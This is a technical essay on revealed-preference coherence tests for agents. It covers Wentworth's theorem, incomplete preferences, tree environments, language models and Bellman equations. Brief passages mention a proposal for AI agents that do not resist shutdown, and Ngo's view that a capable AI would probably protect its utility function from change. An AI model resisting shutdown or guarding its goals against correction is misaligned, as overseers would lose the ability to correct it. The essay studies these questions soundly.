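Wentworth's theorem of August 2024 concerns the final-value test, in which the observer may choose only the values at the end. Let $v(s)$ be the value of ending in state $s$ at the final time $T$. Then $V(s,T) = v(s)$, and the earlier values follow by working backwards, as in the number game:

$$V(s,t) = \max_{s' \text{ a successor of } s} V(s',t+1).$$

A policy is optimal if it always moves to a successor with the highest value at the next time step. According to the theorem, a policy is optimal only for constant final values if and only if it has "inconsistent revealed preferences transitively between all final states".

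Wentworth's proof starts with a reversal, in which the agent can move to either A or B from two different states at time $t-1$, and moves to A from one and to B from the other. If the policy is optimal, the first choice requires $V(A,t) \ge V(B,t)$ and the second requires $V(B,t) \ge V(A,t)$, so $V(A,t) = V(B,t)$. Let $F(s,t)$ be the final state that the policy reaches from state $s$ at time $t$. Since an optimal policy achieves the best possible value, $V(A,t) = v(F(A,t))$, and likewise for B. The two final states must therefore have the same value. If a second reversal shows that one of them has the same value as a third final state, all three values are equal. When such chains link all the final states, the policy can be optimal only if $v$ is the same for every final state.

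For the other direction, Wentworth groups together the final states that must have equal value, sorts the groups so that chosen ones come above rejected ones, and uses each group's position as its value. This works only if the preferences between the groups have no cycles. He writes that any cycle would be another inconsistent preference, but in his proof he defines inconsistency only for a pair. For example, if the food trader has only one turn, it chooses between cookie and carrot only when it holds a cookie, and each of the other two pairs also comes up in only one situation. There are no reversals, so each food would be a group by itself, but the three groups form a cycle and can't be sorted.

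Both kinds of inconsistency are covered by strong connectivity in a graph whose nodes are the final states. The graph has an arrow from one final state X to another, Y, whenever the policy ends in X from some starting state and time although it could have reached Y. In these terms, the theorem is that a policy is optimal for some non-constant final values exactly when the graph is not strongly connected.

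From state $s$ at time $t$, the policy receives $v(F(s,t))$, while any other policy receives $v(Y)$ for some reachable final state $Y$. The observed policy is optimal if the first value is never smaller, which means that $v(X) \ge v(Y)$ for every arrow from $X$ to $Y$. The earlier proof for weak values then applies unchanged. The proof for strict values also applies. If the graph has no cycle, there are final values for which the policy's final state is strictly better than any other it could have reached.

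It is not necessary to find everything the agent could reach. It is enough to consider one departure from the policy at a time, and so to draw an arrow from $F(s,t)$ to $F(s',t+1)$ for each successor $s'$ of $s$, unless the two are the same. To see this, take any path $s_t, s_{t+1}, \dots, s_T = Y$ and look at where the policy would end up from each state on it:

$$F(s_t,t), \quad F(s_{t+1},t+1), \quad \dots, \quad F(s_T,T) = Y.$$

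Each entry either equals the next or has an arrow to it, so a chain of these arrows leads from $F(s_t,t)$ to Y. The smaller graph therefore has the same components as the full one. In the number game with 100 numbers, ten turns and four operations, this requires checking 4,000 moves.

Suppose a player of that game always adds 2, whatever the number and the turn. On the last turn, a player who holds 8 ends with 10 although subtracting 1 would give 7, and a player who holds 5 ends with 7 although doubling would give 10. This is a reversal, so 7 and 10 must have the same value, and the policy fails the strict test. It passes the weak test because a player who always adds 2 never finishes on 0 if at least one turn is left, which makes the policy optimal when 0 is worth nothing and every other number is worth 1.

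Wentworth's own example of a policy that fails is to always stay in the current state, although the agent could move from any state to any other. For staying to be optimal, every state must be at least as good as every other, so only constant values fit, as with A and B.

The result changes if the agent cannot get from some states to others. For an agent that always stays put, the arrows of the comparison graph are the moves that the environment allows. Staying put therefore fails exactly when the agent could eventually get from every state to every other. On a staircase that only goes down, an agent that never moves passes strictly, because it may value the higher steps more. For a stone that has no available moves in the model, the graph has no arrows and any values fit.

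The theorem assumes that the agent knows which state it is in. Wentworth points out that the proof fails without this assumption, because assigning values to the earlier states no longer makes sense. He regards the assumption of exact optimality as less important, since the argument extends easily to nearly optimal policies.

### Incomplete preferences

A value function ranks any two states or makes them equal, but an agent that passes the test may have no such complete ranking. Suppose an observer sees it make only two choices, tea over coffee and the train over the bus. Six rankings of the four options, without ties, fit both choices. Some put tea above the train and others put it below, but the agent has never compared the two and may have no preference between them. Any relation without cycles can be extended to a complete ranking, which is why Dean and Martin, in *How Consistent are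 your Choice Data?*, can treat it as an incomplete observation of a consistent ordering.

An agent can also lack a preference between two options even when it has to choose one. The philosopher Elliott Thornley, who writes on LessWrong as EJT, calls this a preferential gap and distinguishes it from indifference. Suppose someone has no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. If she is indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg should make her choose the egg. If she has a preferential gap, she may still have no preference between the egg with the dollar and the album, even though she prefers the egg with the dollar to the egg alone. In that case, her preferences are incomplete but have no cycles.

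Whether she passes depends on how she chooses when she has no preference. Suppose she makes one choice for each pair among the album, the egg and the egg with a dollar. She takes the egg with a dollar over the plain egg, but has no preference between the album and either egg, so four policies are possible. Three of them pass strictly. The fourth takes the plain egg over the album and the album over the egg with a dollar, which completes a cycle. If she passes, the values will give a definite ranking of all three options, although her preferences do not rank the album against either egg.

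Revealing the gap takes more choices. In one of Thornley's examples, adapted to the album and the egg, an agent trades the album for the egg, trades the egg back for the album, and then refuses to trade the album for the egg plus a dollar. The first two trades require the album and the plain egg to have equal value, and the refusal requires the album to be worth at least as much as the egg plus a dollar. These three choices still pass the weak test, because a value function can rank the egg plus a dollar below the other two options. If the agent also chooses the egg plus a dollar over the plain egg, all three options lie in one component and must have the same value.

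Random choice can also reveal a gap. Suppose the agent tosses a coin to choose between the album and the egg, and still does so after someone adds a dollar to the egg, but always takes the egg with a dollar over the plain one. Under the first rule for ties, no value function fits, because the album would need the same value as both eggs while the egg with a dollar needed a higher value than the plain one. *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* uses such gaps in a proposal for AI agents that do not resist shutdown. Its agents have no preference between a shorter and a longer run, which makes their preferences incomplete and rules out a single real-valued utility function. The paper uses "preferences" to mean only patterns of behaviour.

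More broadly, Thornley argues that no theorem shows that an agent must maximise expected utility to avoid dominated strategies, which leave it worse off by its own standards than another strategy would have. The best-known result, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, shows that an agent's preferences fit expected utility exactly when they satisfy four axioms, one of which is completeness. The theorem does not mention dominated strategies. Thornley says in a comment that no theorems imply that agents need complete preferences to avoid such strategies.

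The usual argument for completeness is that an agent with incomplete preferences can be led to lose money. Suppose an agent has an egg and a dollar. Its preferences allow it to trade both for an album, and then to trade the album for an egg alone, which leaves it a dollar poorer. Thornley proposes that the agent never choose anything worse than an option it has already turned down. Under this rule, the agent keeps the album, because an egg alone is worse than the egg and dollar it gave up.

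An agent can fail the test without following a dominated strategy. Suppose the agent follows Thornley's rule and ends up with the album when it could have had either egg. On another occasion it starts with the album, has turned nothing down, and trades the album for a plain egg. Given a direct choice between the eggs, it takes the one with a dollar. The comparison graph now has arrows from the album to the egg with a dollar, from that egg to the plain egg, and from the plain egg back to the album. If the observer may assign values only to the three objects, the agent fails even the weak test. Yet it has never ended up with anything that it likes less than something it could have had.

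Wentworth and David Lorell doubt that such gaps would last. In *Why Not Subagents?* they imagine two people, John and David, who share a pizza and swap it for another only if both agree. Both like sausage best and cheese least. In between, John ranks pepperoni first, then mushroom, then anchovy, while David ranks anchovy first, then pepperoni, then mushroom. The pair will therefore not trade anchovy for mushroom or pepperoni, or either of those for anchovy. If we treat the pair as one agent and look only at its choices between the current pizza and the one on offer, the comparison graph has three components: sausage at the top, cheese at the bottom, and the other three toppings together in the middle. The pair passes only weakly, and the values that fit are equal for pepperoni and mushroom, although both people prefer pepperoni.

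John and David can do better with a contract. John agrees to stop blocking trades from mushroom to anchovy, and David agrees to stop blocking trades from anchovy to pepperoni, each with some probability. They set the probabilities so that they end up with anchovy as often as before but sometimes get pepperoni instead of mushroom, which they both prefer. If both stop blocking, the pair has a complete ranking and passes the test strictly. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that agents with incomplete preferences have an incentive to complete them. They call their argument intuitive rather than fully rigorous, and note that it assumes John and David expect the same offers. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* rejects their claim that incomplete preferences lead to strictly dominated strategies, and gives theorems in response.

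Wentworth's theorem does not depend on who is right, because it does not involve trades or losses. Wentworth argues that coherence is about revealed preferences, which a system usually has even if one prefers to describe it with another kind of preference, and that the two kinds may differ. This is a good defence of the test, since its result depends only on what the agent chooses. But it does not answer Thornley's objection to inferring complete preferences from a theorem, and passing the test cannot show whether an agent's preferences are complete. An agent with gaps in its preferences could randomly pick a complete ranking that respects the preferences it does have, and follow it from then on. It would pass the strict test and make the same choices as an agent that had cared about the whole ranking from the start.

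## Environments without cycles: trees, merging paths and histories

Two choices can contradict each other only if they involve some of the same states. The food trader fails because it takes each food in one decision and gives it up in another. In some environments no state comes up twice, so every deterministic policy passes. Dylan Xu pointed this out in the 2024 exchange with Wentworth, using a deterministic forest as his example.

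### Every policy passes in a tree

In a tree environment, no state recurs and at most one path joins any two states. Every state except the starting one has exactly one predecessor, and the process ends at terminal states, where no moves remain. A forest is a group of separate trees.

In the proof for the successor test, the observer gives a value of 1 to every state that the policy picks and 0 to every other state. Each state is an option in only one decision, so the policy never picks a state in one decision and passes it over in another. The chosen option is therefore strictly better than the alternatives in every decision.

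In the final-value test, the value of each branch is the value of the best terminal state below it. The observer starts by giving every terminal state a value of 0, then works upwards from the decisions nearest the end. At each decision, the observer raises the values of all the terminal states below the policy's chosen branch by a constant large enough to make that branch strictly better than the others. The branches share no states, so the other branches keep their values. Every value below the chosen branch rises by the same amount, so the choices already settled there stay optimal. Once the observer has done this for the starting state, the policy is strictly optimal everywhere.

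A tree with seven states is enough to try this out. State 1 leads to 2 and 3, state 2 leads to 4 and 5, and state 3 leads to 6 and 7. Suppose the policy goes from 1 to 2, from 2 to 5 and from 3 to 6. The values then develop as follows:

| Step | $v(4)$ | $v(5)$ | $v(6)$ | $v(7)$ | $V(2)$ | $V(3)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Add 1 below the choice at 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
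| Add 1 below the choice at 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Add 1 below the choice at 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

With the values in the last row, all three choices are strictly best. The same procedure works for the other seven policies.

In the last row, each terminal state is worth 2 minus the number of times the agent must depart from the policy to get there, which is zero for state 5, one for states 4 and 6, and two for state 7. The observer can use a similar shortcut in any tree by giving each terminal state a value of $-d$, where $d$ is the number of departures needed to reach it. If the agent has already departed $d$ times, following the policy from then on leads to a terminal state worth $-d$, while any further departure leads to one worth $-d-1$ or less.

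This is the same penalty that made every policy optimal when payoffs could depend on actions. In a tree, only one path leads to each terminal state, so the observer can add up the penalties along that path and apply the total at the end. Restricting payoffs to terminal states therefore doesn't rule out any policy.

Discounting requires a small change to the proof. Adding a constant could change how terminal states at different distances compare, so the observer starts with values of 1 and multiplies them instead. All the values below the chosen branch then grow by the same factor, so their order stays the same.

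### Paths that merge

A policy can fail these tests even in an environment without cycles. Suppose the agent can move from P to X or Y, and from Q to X or Y, and the process ends there. Two of the four policies choose the same state from both P and Q, and they pass strictly. The other two make opposite choices, such as X from P and Y from Q. This is the reversal from Wentworth's proof, which forces X and Y to have equal values, so both policies fail the final-value test. They pass the weak successor test only because the observer can still give P and Q different values, even though those values explain neither choice.

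The agent can never return to a state in this environment, and there is only one route from P to X, from P to Y, and so on. But the environment is not a tree, because X and Y can each be entered from two different states.

The difference grows quickly with the number of decisions. If ten states can each lead to either X or Y, there are 1,024 policies. Only two pass strictly, the one that always chooses X and the one that always chooses Y. A tree with ten decisions between two options also has 1,024 policies, and all of them pass.

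Paths can also merge later, and then only the final-value test detects a conflict. Suppose a woman can walk home through the park or past a bakery, where she can buy a cake or not. She walks through the park, but she would buy the cake if she were outside the bakery. Her two decisions share no options, so she passes the successor test strictly, for example with a higher value for the park than for the bakery.

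Suppose that only the end state matters, and that coming home without a cake is the same end state whichever way she walked. She chooses the park and ends up without a cake when she could have had one, so having no cake must be at least as good as having one. Her choice at the bakery implies the reverse. The two end states must therefore have equal values, and she fails the test. She may be sensibly avoiding temptation, but values on the end states cannot express this.

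If she would walk past the bakery without buying anything, both routes lead to the same end state, so they must have the same value. Final values can then explain why she buys no cake, but not why she prefers the park. Always taking the park route would count against her under the rule that an agent must choose randomly between tied options, but not under the more permissive rule.

### Adding time to the state

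The policy that always moves between A and B fails because of a cycle. Adding time to the state removes the cycle, because A at noon and A at one o'clock become separate states and the agent can never return to either. This is the setting of Wentworth's theorem.

The paths still merge, because the agent can reach A or B at one o'clock from either state at noon. The policy of always moving picks B from A and A from B, while the policy of always staying picks A from A and B from B. Both fail for the same reason as the agent with opposite choices at P and Q. The two policies that settle in one state still pass.

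With ten moves, there are 20 decisions, one for each of the two states at each of the ten times, so there are $2^{20}$, or 1,048,576, policies. To pass the successor test strictly, a policy must choose the same next state from A and B at each time, which leaves $2^{10}$, or 1,024, policies.

The final-value test is more lenient here, because half of all policies pass it. If B is worth more at the end, the last move must lead to B from both states. A and B are then equally valuable just before that move, since the agent can reach B from either, so all earlier choices are ties and the agent may make them in any way. Always staying and always moving both fail, because under each policy the last move from A and the last move from B lead to different states.

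An observer who sees only one run cannot find a failure of the successor test once time is part of the state, because the options at one time never come up again at another. Suppose the agent starts in A at noon, is in B at one o'clock and is back in A at two. A value function explains these choices if B has the higher value at one o'clock and A has the higher value at two. The policy fails the test only because it also specifies what the agent would have done in B at noon.

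### Adding history to the state

If the state includes the whole history, paths can no longer merge. An agent that has gone from A to B and back is in a different state from one that has stayed in A. Every state has only one predecessor, the same history without its last step. The environment becomes a tree, or a forest if it has several starting states, and every deterministic policy passes both tests.

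For the policy that always moves, the observer can subtract 1 from the value of a final history for each time the agent stayed put. The agent then cares only about its final state, but that state includes a complete record of its movements. With ten steps and two possible starting states, the environment grows from 22 states with time included to 4,094 histories.

A value function can explain the policy of always moving if each state also records where the agent was one step earlier. Let AB mean that the agent is now in B and was just in A, and define AA, BA and BB in the same way. An agent in A can go to AA or AB, regardless of how it reached A. If AB and BA have value 1, and AA and BB have value 0, always moving is strictly best.

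The same construction works in every deterministic environment, for any policy that depends only on the current state. The observer gives 1 to each pair of states that matches a move the policy makes and 0 to every other pair. This rewards moves, as the ferry captain's fares do. Only policies that use the memory can then fail the successor test. For example, an agent that leaves A when it has just arrived, but stays if it was already there, ranks AB above AA in the first case and below it in the second.

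### Ngo's two definitions

Richard Ngo had raised this problem five years earlier in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019). He examined the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's argument that sufficiently optimised agents will appear coherent, because strong optimisation should remove any self-defeating behaviour that humans can predict. Ngo noted that the usual axioms of expected utility concern an agent's preferences at a single moment, while Yudkowsky's claim concerns behaviour over time. To apply coherence to behaviour, one first has to decide what the agent's preferences are about.

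Ngo defined coherence in two ways. In the first, preferences are over world-states, which are snapshots of the universe at an instant. An agent is coherent if its choices fit fixed values for those states that satisfy the Bellman equations. In the second, preferences are over world-trajectories, which are complete histories of the universe. All behaviour is coherent under this definition, as Shah had already pointed out.

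His example is an agent that pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley, and $50 to return to San Francisco. If preferences concern trajectories, the agent may like travelling in a circle. Yudkowsky uses such a trip as an example of incoherence, so Ngo inferred that he meant preferences over states.

But Ngo found that definition unsatisfactory too. No coherence theorem requires an agent to keep the same utility function over time, although he accepted that a very capable AI would probably protect its own from change. More seriously, the definition excludes reasonable goals. Someone may want to write a book that at least one person reads every year for a thousand years. There may be no snapshot of the world that contains enough information to tell whether they succeeded. Another example, which Ngo credited to Rohin Shah, is a musician who wants to play a whole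 song and would not be satisfied with playing the last note while falsely believing they had played the rest.

Finally, the traveller never returns to exactly the same state. She is slightly older, remembers the journey and may be sunburnt. Ngo concluded that no behaviour counts as incoherent under the state-based definition either, since every real choice is between new outcomes. The definition constrains behaviour only if we group outcomes by the features humans consider important and leave out features that extend over time. He thought the standard coherence arguments no longer apply after this grouping. He recommended giving up formal coherence as a predictor of real-world behaviour and using Shah's more openly subjective notion of goal-directedness instead. In a later note, he said he was no longer confident that the two definitions were useful but still stood by his general argument.

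Of the differences Ngo lists, ageing only adds time to the state. A value function can then explain any single journey, which is what Ngo was discussing, but a full policy can still fail the test because different journeys can lead to the same place at the same time. If the state also includes memories of the route, those journeys end in different states, and a value function can explain every policy. An observer who wants a test that some policies can fail must therefore ignore at least some of what the agent remembers. This may be reasonable for a number game with fixed rules, but it's harder to justify for an agent in the real world, where a memory may contain useful information.

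### The same consequences in different trees

A decision tree by itself can't make a policy fail, but the economist Peter Hammond placed strong demands on behaviour in trees. In 1988 he proposed that behaviour should depend only on the consequences within reach, not on the shape of the tree. Several terminal states may have the same consequence. Whenever the agent faces the same set of consequences, it must choose the same ones. Hammond also requires an agent to behave in the remaining part of a tree as it would if that part were the whole problem.

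In the tree with seven states, suppose that states 4 and 6 both mean tea, and states 5 and 7 both mean coffee. The policy from the table now fails, because it chooses coffee at state 2 and tea at state 3. Of the eight policies, only the four that choose the same drink at both states pass. The choice at state 1 no longer matters, since both branches offer the same drinks.

Hammond (2022), in *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences*, uses an example from the statistician Leonard Savage. A man buying a car for $2,134.56 is tempted to add a radio, which would bring the total to $2,228.41, because the difference seems trifling. Then he realises that if he already had the car, he would not pay $93.85 for a radio. In both situations he ends up with either the car alone for $2,134.56 or the car and radio for $2,228.41, so he should make the same choice in both.

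Hammond's requirements also exclude cycles. Suppose the food trader is offered all three foods at once. If it chooses the carrot, it must also end up with it in a tree where it can either take the cookie immediately or go on to a choice between the carrot and the pizza. But at that later choice it takes the pizza. Similar trees rule out the other two foods, so the trader cannot meet the requirements in every tree.

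Hammond applies this kind of reasoning to every finite decision tree, including trees with chance events, and derives that preferences are complete and transitive and satisfy the independence axiom of expected utility theory. With a continuity condition and some further assumptions, the agent must act as if it maximised subjective expected utility. Completeness follows easily, though, because Hammond counts two options as equally good if the agent would not regret choosing either. An agent with a gap in its preferences can therefore look indifferent.

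The theory has content because it treats some outcomes as the same, but one can always distinguish them by describing them more finely. *Consequentialism in Dynamic Games* describes a person whose preferences depend on whether Barbara would have started shouting in a situation that never arises. This person is a consequentialist if consequences include what Barbara would have done, but not if they include only what people actually do. Likewise, if tea after one route is a different consequence from tea after another, the tree with seven states again permits all eight policies.

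### Language models

A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Xu noted that researchers commonly treat the text so far as the state and the next token as the action. Each text can be reached from its starting prompt in only one way, by adding the missing tokens in order, so the environment for each prompt is a tree. Any model that always picks the same token after a given text therefore passes both tests, whatever it writes, which Xu found unsatisfying.

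Models often choose tokens at random instead, with probabilities they compute from the text so far. Under ordinary optimality, tokens that could be chosen at the same point must tie in value, even if one has a probability of 99% and another 1%. If every token always has some chance, all complete texts must have the same value, and the model fails the final-value test. If the software excludes unlikely tokens before choosing, only the texts that remain possible have to tie, and the others can be worth less.

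The entropy bonus that Cao and colleagues use removes the need for ties. With payoffs only at the end and a bonus of weight $\lambda$, the value of a state and the probability of each next state are

$$V(s) = \lambda \log \sum_{s'} e^{V(s')/\lambda}, \qquad \pi(s' \mid s) = e^{(V(s') - V(s))/\lambda}.$$

Suppose each complete text is worth $\lambda \log p(\text{text})$, where $p$ is the probability that the model writes it. Let $P(s)$ be the total probability of all complete texts that begin with $s$. Working backwards from the end gives $V(s) = \lambda \log P(s)$, because the logarithm and the exponential cancel and the sum adds up the probabilities of the continuations. The formula for the policy then gives

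$$\pi(s' \mid s) = \frac{P(s')}{P(s)},$$

which is the model's own probability of writing that next token. With $\lambda = 1$, the end value is simply $\log p(\text{text})$.

The tree with seven states can serve as a tiny language model that writes two letters, each an "a" or a "b". Suppose it starts with "a" 60% of the time. After "a" it writes another "a" with probability 0.55, and after "b" it writes "a" with probability 0.9. The table gives end values for the model when it samples and when it always takes the likelier letter:

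| Text | Probability | End value when sampling, $\lambda = 1$ | End value when taking the likelier letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| aa | 0.33 | −1.11 | 2 |
| ab | 0.27 | −1.31 | 1 |
| ba | 0.36 | −1.02 | 1 |
| bb | 0.04 | −3.22 | 0 |

When the model always takes the more likely letter, it writes "aa", although "ba" is the most likely complete text. This policy would therefore not be optimal for the values in the third column without the entropy bonus, but it is optimal for those in the fourth column, which count only departures from it. With the bonus, starting with "a" has a value of $\log 0.6$ (about −0.51), and starting with "b" has a value of $\log 0.4$ (about −0.92). Starting with "a" has the higher value because it has two fairly likely continuations.

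For a given $\lambda$, the sampling probabilities determine the end values up to an added constant. The small model has three independent probabilities, and its four end values have three independent differences. These two counts are equal in any tree. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) notes that the soft Bellman equation becomes the ordinary one as $\lambda$ goes to 0. The end values $\lambda \log p(\text{text})$ then shrink towards 0 for every text, so the ties return.

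Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) reached a similar result in *From r to Q* while studying direct preference optimisation, a method for training language models on human comparisons between answers. They showed that, if the agent also receives an entropy bonus, a language model's scores for the next token are always the best estimates of future reward for some reward function, which may depend on each token. Adding the same number to all the scores after a given text changes the rewards but not the probabilities, so the model's behaviour leaves one free number per state, as Cao and colleagues found. If payoffs are allowed only at the end, the only remaining freedom is to add a constant to all end values.

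More recently, Blondel, Sander and colleagues (2025) proved in *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models* that one can convert each of these two kinds of model into the other exactly. An autoregressive model chooses one token after another, while an energy-based model scores complete texts and makes higher-scoring ones more likely. To turn scores for complete texts into next-token scores, one adds each token's share of the score to the soft value of the text that results from choosing that token. If the score does not divide up between tokens, one can put all of it in the last step.

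Converting next-token scores to rewards takes computation proportional to the length of the text, but converting rewards to next-token scores takes computation that grows exponentially with length, because it requires summing over all possible continuations. Blondel and colleagues trained tiny models of both kinds and found that they reached the same minimum loss, as the theory predicts. They conclude that next-token prediction does not itself prevent a model from looking ahead, although a real model may fail to learn the right scores.

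This result shows what such models can represent, not that a particular model plans. The conversion works for every set of next-token probabilities, including those of a model that picks letters at random. The soft value of a text so far is the logarithm of the probability of all its continuations, whether or not the model computes anything about them.

Grouping texts by what they lead to, as Hammond does, could give a test that a language model can fail. For example, an observer could offer a model tea or coffee in several wordings and record only which drink it picks. A model that picks tea under one wording and coffee under another would have made opposite choices from the same two options. Xu considered moving to a different environment but expected this to get complicated quickly, because a model's probabilities depend on the exact text it receives. If two wordings count as the same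 state, the model may not have a single policy in that state.

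## Environments with cycles: why terminal states or discounting are needed

In a tree, or in a game with a last turn, the observer can start from the values at the end and work backwards. Many environments have no end, such as a building where an agent can walk from any room to any other as often as it likes. In such an environment, the payoff-free equation fits every policy equally well, so the observer has to add terminal states or discounting before the test can rule out any policy.

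### Only constant values solve the equation

With no payoff, no time limit and no discount, the Bellman equation is

$$V(s) = \max_a \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,V(s').$$

Suppose there are finitely many states and the agent can get from every state to every other. Then only constant functions solve the equation. To prove this, let $m$ be the lowest value of any state, and let $s$ be a state with $V(s) = m$. The best action in $s$ has an expected next-state value of $m$, so every other action there has one of at most $m$. Since no state has a value below $m$, these expected values can be that low only if every successor of $s$ has the value $m$. The same argument applies to the successors of those states, and so on to every state the agent can reach from $s$, which is all of them.

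If actions are deterministic, there is a shorter proof. The equation makes $V(s)$ at least as large as the value of each successor, so no move can raise the value. Since the agent can get from X to Y and from Y to X, $V(X) = V(Y)$. This proof also works with infinitely many states, but the proof for stochastic actions does not. For example, a walker on the integers who steps right with probability 2/3 and left with probability 1/3 can get from any integer to any other, yet the non-constant function $V(n) = 2^{-n}$ solves the equation.

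Computer scientists who verify probabilistic systems use a version of this proof that starts from the largest value instead of the smallest. Phalakarn, Tsai and Hasuo (2025) call it the maximality inheritance principle in *Widest Path Games and Maximality Inheritance in Bounded Value Iteration*. They take two solutions of a Bellman equation and look at a state where the gap between them is largest. In a process without choices, all the successors of that state must have the same gap, and so must every state reachable from it. This version also requires finitely many states, because otherwise there may be no largest gap.

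When $V$ is constant, every action attains the maximum in every state, so the equation says nothing about any policy. In the environment with A and B, it reads

$$V(A) = \max\{V(A), V(B)\}, \qquad V(B) = \max\{V(A), V(B)\}.$$

The right-hand sides are identical, so $V(A) = V(B)$. All four policies then get the same result, including the sensible one that moves from A to B and stays there. That policy passes the successor test with $V(A) = 0$ and $V(B) = 1$. But those values violate the equation, because an agent in A can reach B in one step, so $V(A)$ should also be 1.

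Wentworth's informal argument against always moving relies on the successor test, which only compares the options at each choice. The test doesn't require the current state's value to equal that of the best option. If we added that requirement without a time limit, the argument would count equally against the two policies that settle in one state. A final time removes this problem because A and B can differ in value at the end.

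Values can differ if some moves are irreversible. Suppose the building has a door that leads to a courtyard and locks behind the agent. Under the equation, all the rooms must still have the same value, so the agent has no reason to prefer one room to another. This value must be at least that of the courtyard. The rooms form what verification researchers call an end component, a set of states in which the agent can stay forever and get from any state to any other with certainty. *The Complexity of Graph-Based Reductions for Reachability in Markov Decision Processes* (2017) notes that all states in an end component have the same maximal probability of reaching a target.

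### Three repairs

The observer needs to give the values a source. There are three ways to do this:

| Source of value | Equation | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| A final time | $V(s,T) = v(s)$, and before that $V(s,t) = \max_a \mathbb{E}[V(s',t+1)]$ | The process ends at a known time, and the agent cares only where it is then |
| Terminal states | $V(g) = u(g)$ in each terminal state $g$, and elsewhere $V(s) = \gamma \max_a \mathbb{E}[V(s')]$ | The environment has exits, and the agent gains nothing before it takes one |
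| State payoffs | $V(s) = R(s) + \gamma \max_a \mathbb{E}[V(s')]$ | The agent may care about any state it passes through |

Wentworth's theorem uses a final time. This suits a game with ten turns, but in the building the observer would have to invent a deadline and let the policy depend on the time left. State payoffs need neither a deadline nor an exit, and they lead back to the successor test. They also restrict the value function least, because every value function can be produced by some choice of state payoffs. Terminal states keep the idea of a distant goal without a deadline, but they also need some discounting.

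Discounting alone makes the problem worse, so the table does not list it as a repair. With no terminal states and no payoffs, the equation becomes $V(s) = \gamma \max_a \mathbb{E}[V(s')]$. Let $M$ be the largest absolute value of $V$ in any state. The right-hand side is at most $\gamma M$ in absolute value, so $M \le \gamma M$. Since $\gamma < 1$, $M$ must be 0. The only solution is therefore $V = 0$, whereas without discounting any constant $V$ is a solution.

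*Suboptimality Bounds for Stochastic Shortest Path Problems* (2012) describes a discount factor $\beta$ as equivalent to a probability of $1-\beta$ that the process moves to a terminal state at each step. For example, an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 behaves like one that has a 10% chance of being stopped at every step. Discounting therefore supplies a terminal state, but that state is worth 0 and the agent's actions don't affect the chance of reaching it.

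### Why terminal states need a discount

Suppose the agent can leave B through a door to a terminal state G, which is worth 1, and that there is no discount. The equations are now

$$V(A) = \max\{V(A), V(B)\}, \qquad V(B) = \max\{V(A), V(B), 1\}.$$

The equations have the solution $V(A) = V(B) = 1$, which is correct because an agent in either state can reach G. But $V(A) = V(B) = 7$ is also a solution. An agent with these values would go to A instead of taking the door because A seems to be worth 7, but A has that value only because B does. Nothing in the environment is worth more than 1. According to *Value Iteration with Guessing for Markov Chains and Markov Decision Processes* (2025), a single state with a loop is enough to cause this problem.

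Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues (2025), in *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs*, study the same equation with the value of every target state set to 1. Assigning 1 to all the other states as well always solves the equation, even if the agent can't reach a target from some of them. The true probabilities of reaching a target are the smallest solution.

Even with the correct values, $V(A) = V(B) = 1$, an agent in B is indifferent between leaving now and going to A, from where it can come back and leave later. If it always puts off leaving, it moves between A and B forever and never receives a reward, even though each of its choices attains the maximum in the equation. To certify that an agent can reach a target with at least a given probability, Chatterjee and colleagues therefore require a second number for each state. It bounds the number of steps on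 some route to the target that uses only actions whose expected next-state value is no lower than the current state's value. This number must be finite for every state with a positive value.

In operations research, the same difficulty arises in stochastic shortest path problems, where an agent tries to reach a goal state at the lowest cost. Dimitri Bertsekas and John Tsitsiklis gave conditions in 1991 under which the undiscounted equation works as it should, and *Bayesian learning for the stochastic shortest path problem* (2026) restates them. A policy is proper if it reaches the goal with probability 1 from every state. The conditions are that at least one proper policy exists and that every improper policy has a value of minus infinity from some state. Without payoffs, the second condition fails because an agent that circles forever gets 0 rather than minus infinity.

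*Convex duality for stochastic shortest path problems in known and unknown environments* (2022) avoids such free cycles by assuming that every step cost is at least some positive minimum. *Proper Policies in Infinite-State Stochastic Shortest Path Problems* (2017) instead looks for the best policy among only the proper ones. *On Piecewise Affine Reachability with Bellman Operators* (2025) notes that the equation has only one solution if the environment has no end components, and that these can be removed by collapsing each one to a single state. A and B would become one state with a door to G. This is fine for computing values, but it deletes the choice between A and B, which a coherence test is supposed to examine.

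Combining terminal states with a discount makes cycling lose value without removing any choices. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the door makes B worth 0.9 and A worth 0.81, the only values that solve the equations. Going from B to A is now worth only $0.9 \times 0.81 = 0.729$, less than the 0.9 from leaving, so an agent at B should leave at once.

### Ngo's boundary

In the 2024 exchange, Richard Ngo proposed drawing a boundary around a reward-free part of the environment and testing the policy only inside it. One can represent the rewards for leaving by making the states just outside the boundary terminal and assigning values only to them. Ngo added that one could instead reward the agent only for staying where it is. For a deterministic policy, this is equivalent, because an agent that stays in a state once will stay there forever.

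The agent may keep acting after it leaves the region, so the value $u(g)$ of an exit covers everything that happens afterward, including payoffs elsewhere and even a later return to the region. Inside the region, the Bellman equation depends on the outside only through these exit values. So if a policy is optimal in the whole environment, its choices inside the region must be optimal for some values of the exits.

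Ngo then listed three checks for a deterministic policy, considering only the terminal states that it sometimes goes to:

1. When the policy goes to a terminal state, does it always take the shortest path?
2. For each pair of terminal states, is there a number $k$ such that the policy always goes to one of them unless the path to the other is at least $k$ steps shorter?
3. Do these pairwise results allow the observer to rank all the terminal states?

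He suggested working backwards from the terminal states and recording, for each state, which terminal states the agent can reach and by what path lengths. He also warned against treating a variety of final states as a sign of incoherence, because an agent may end in many different terminal states if they are almost equally good and it takes whichever is close. A measure of coherence would presumably allow only a few contradictions.

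All three checks assume that delay matters. If it didn't, the agent would lose nothing by taking a detour and would have no reason to accept a worse exit that was closer. A discount factor can turn the checks into an exact test.

### Counting steps

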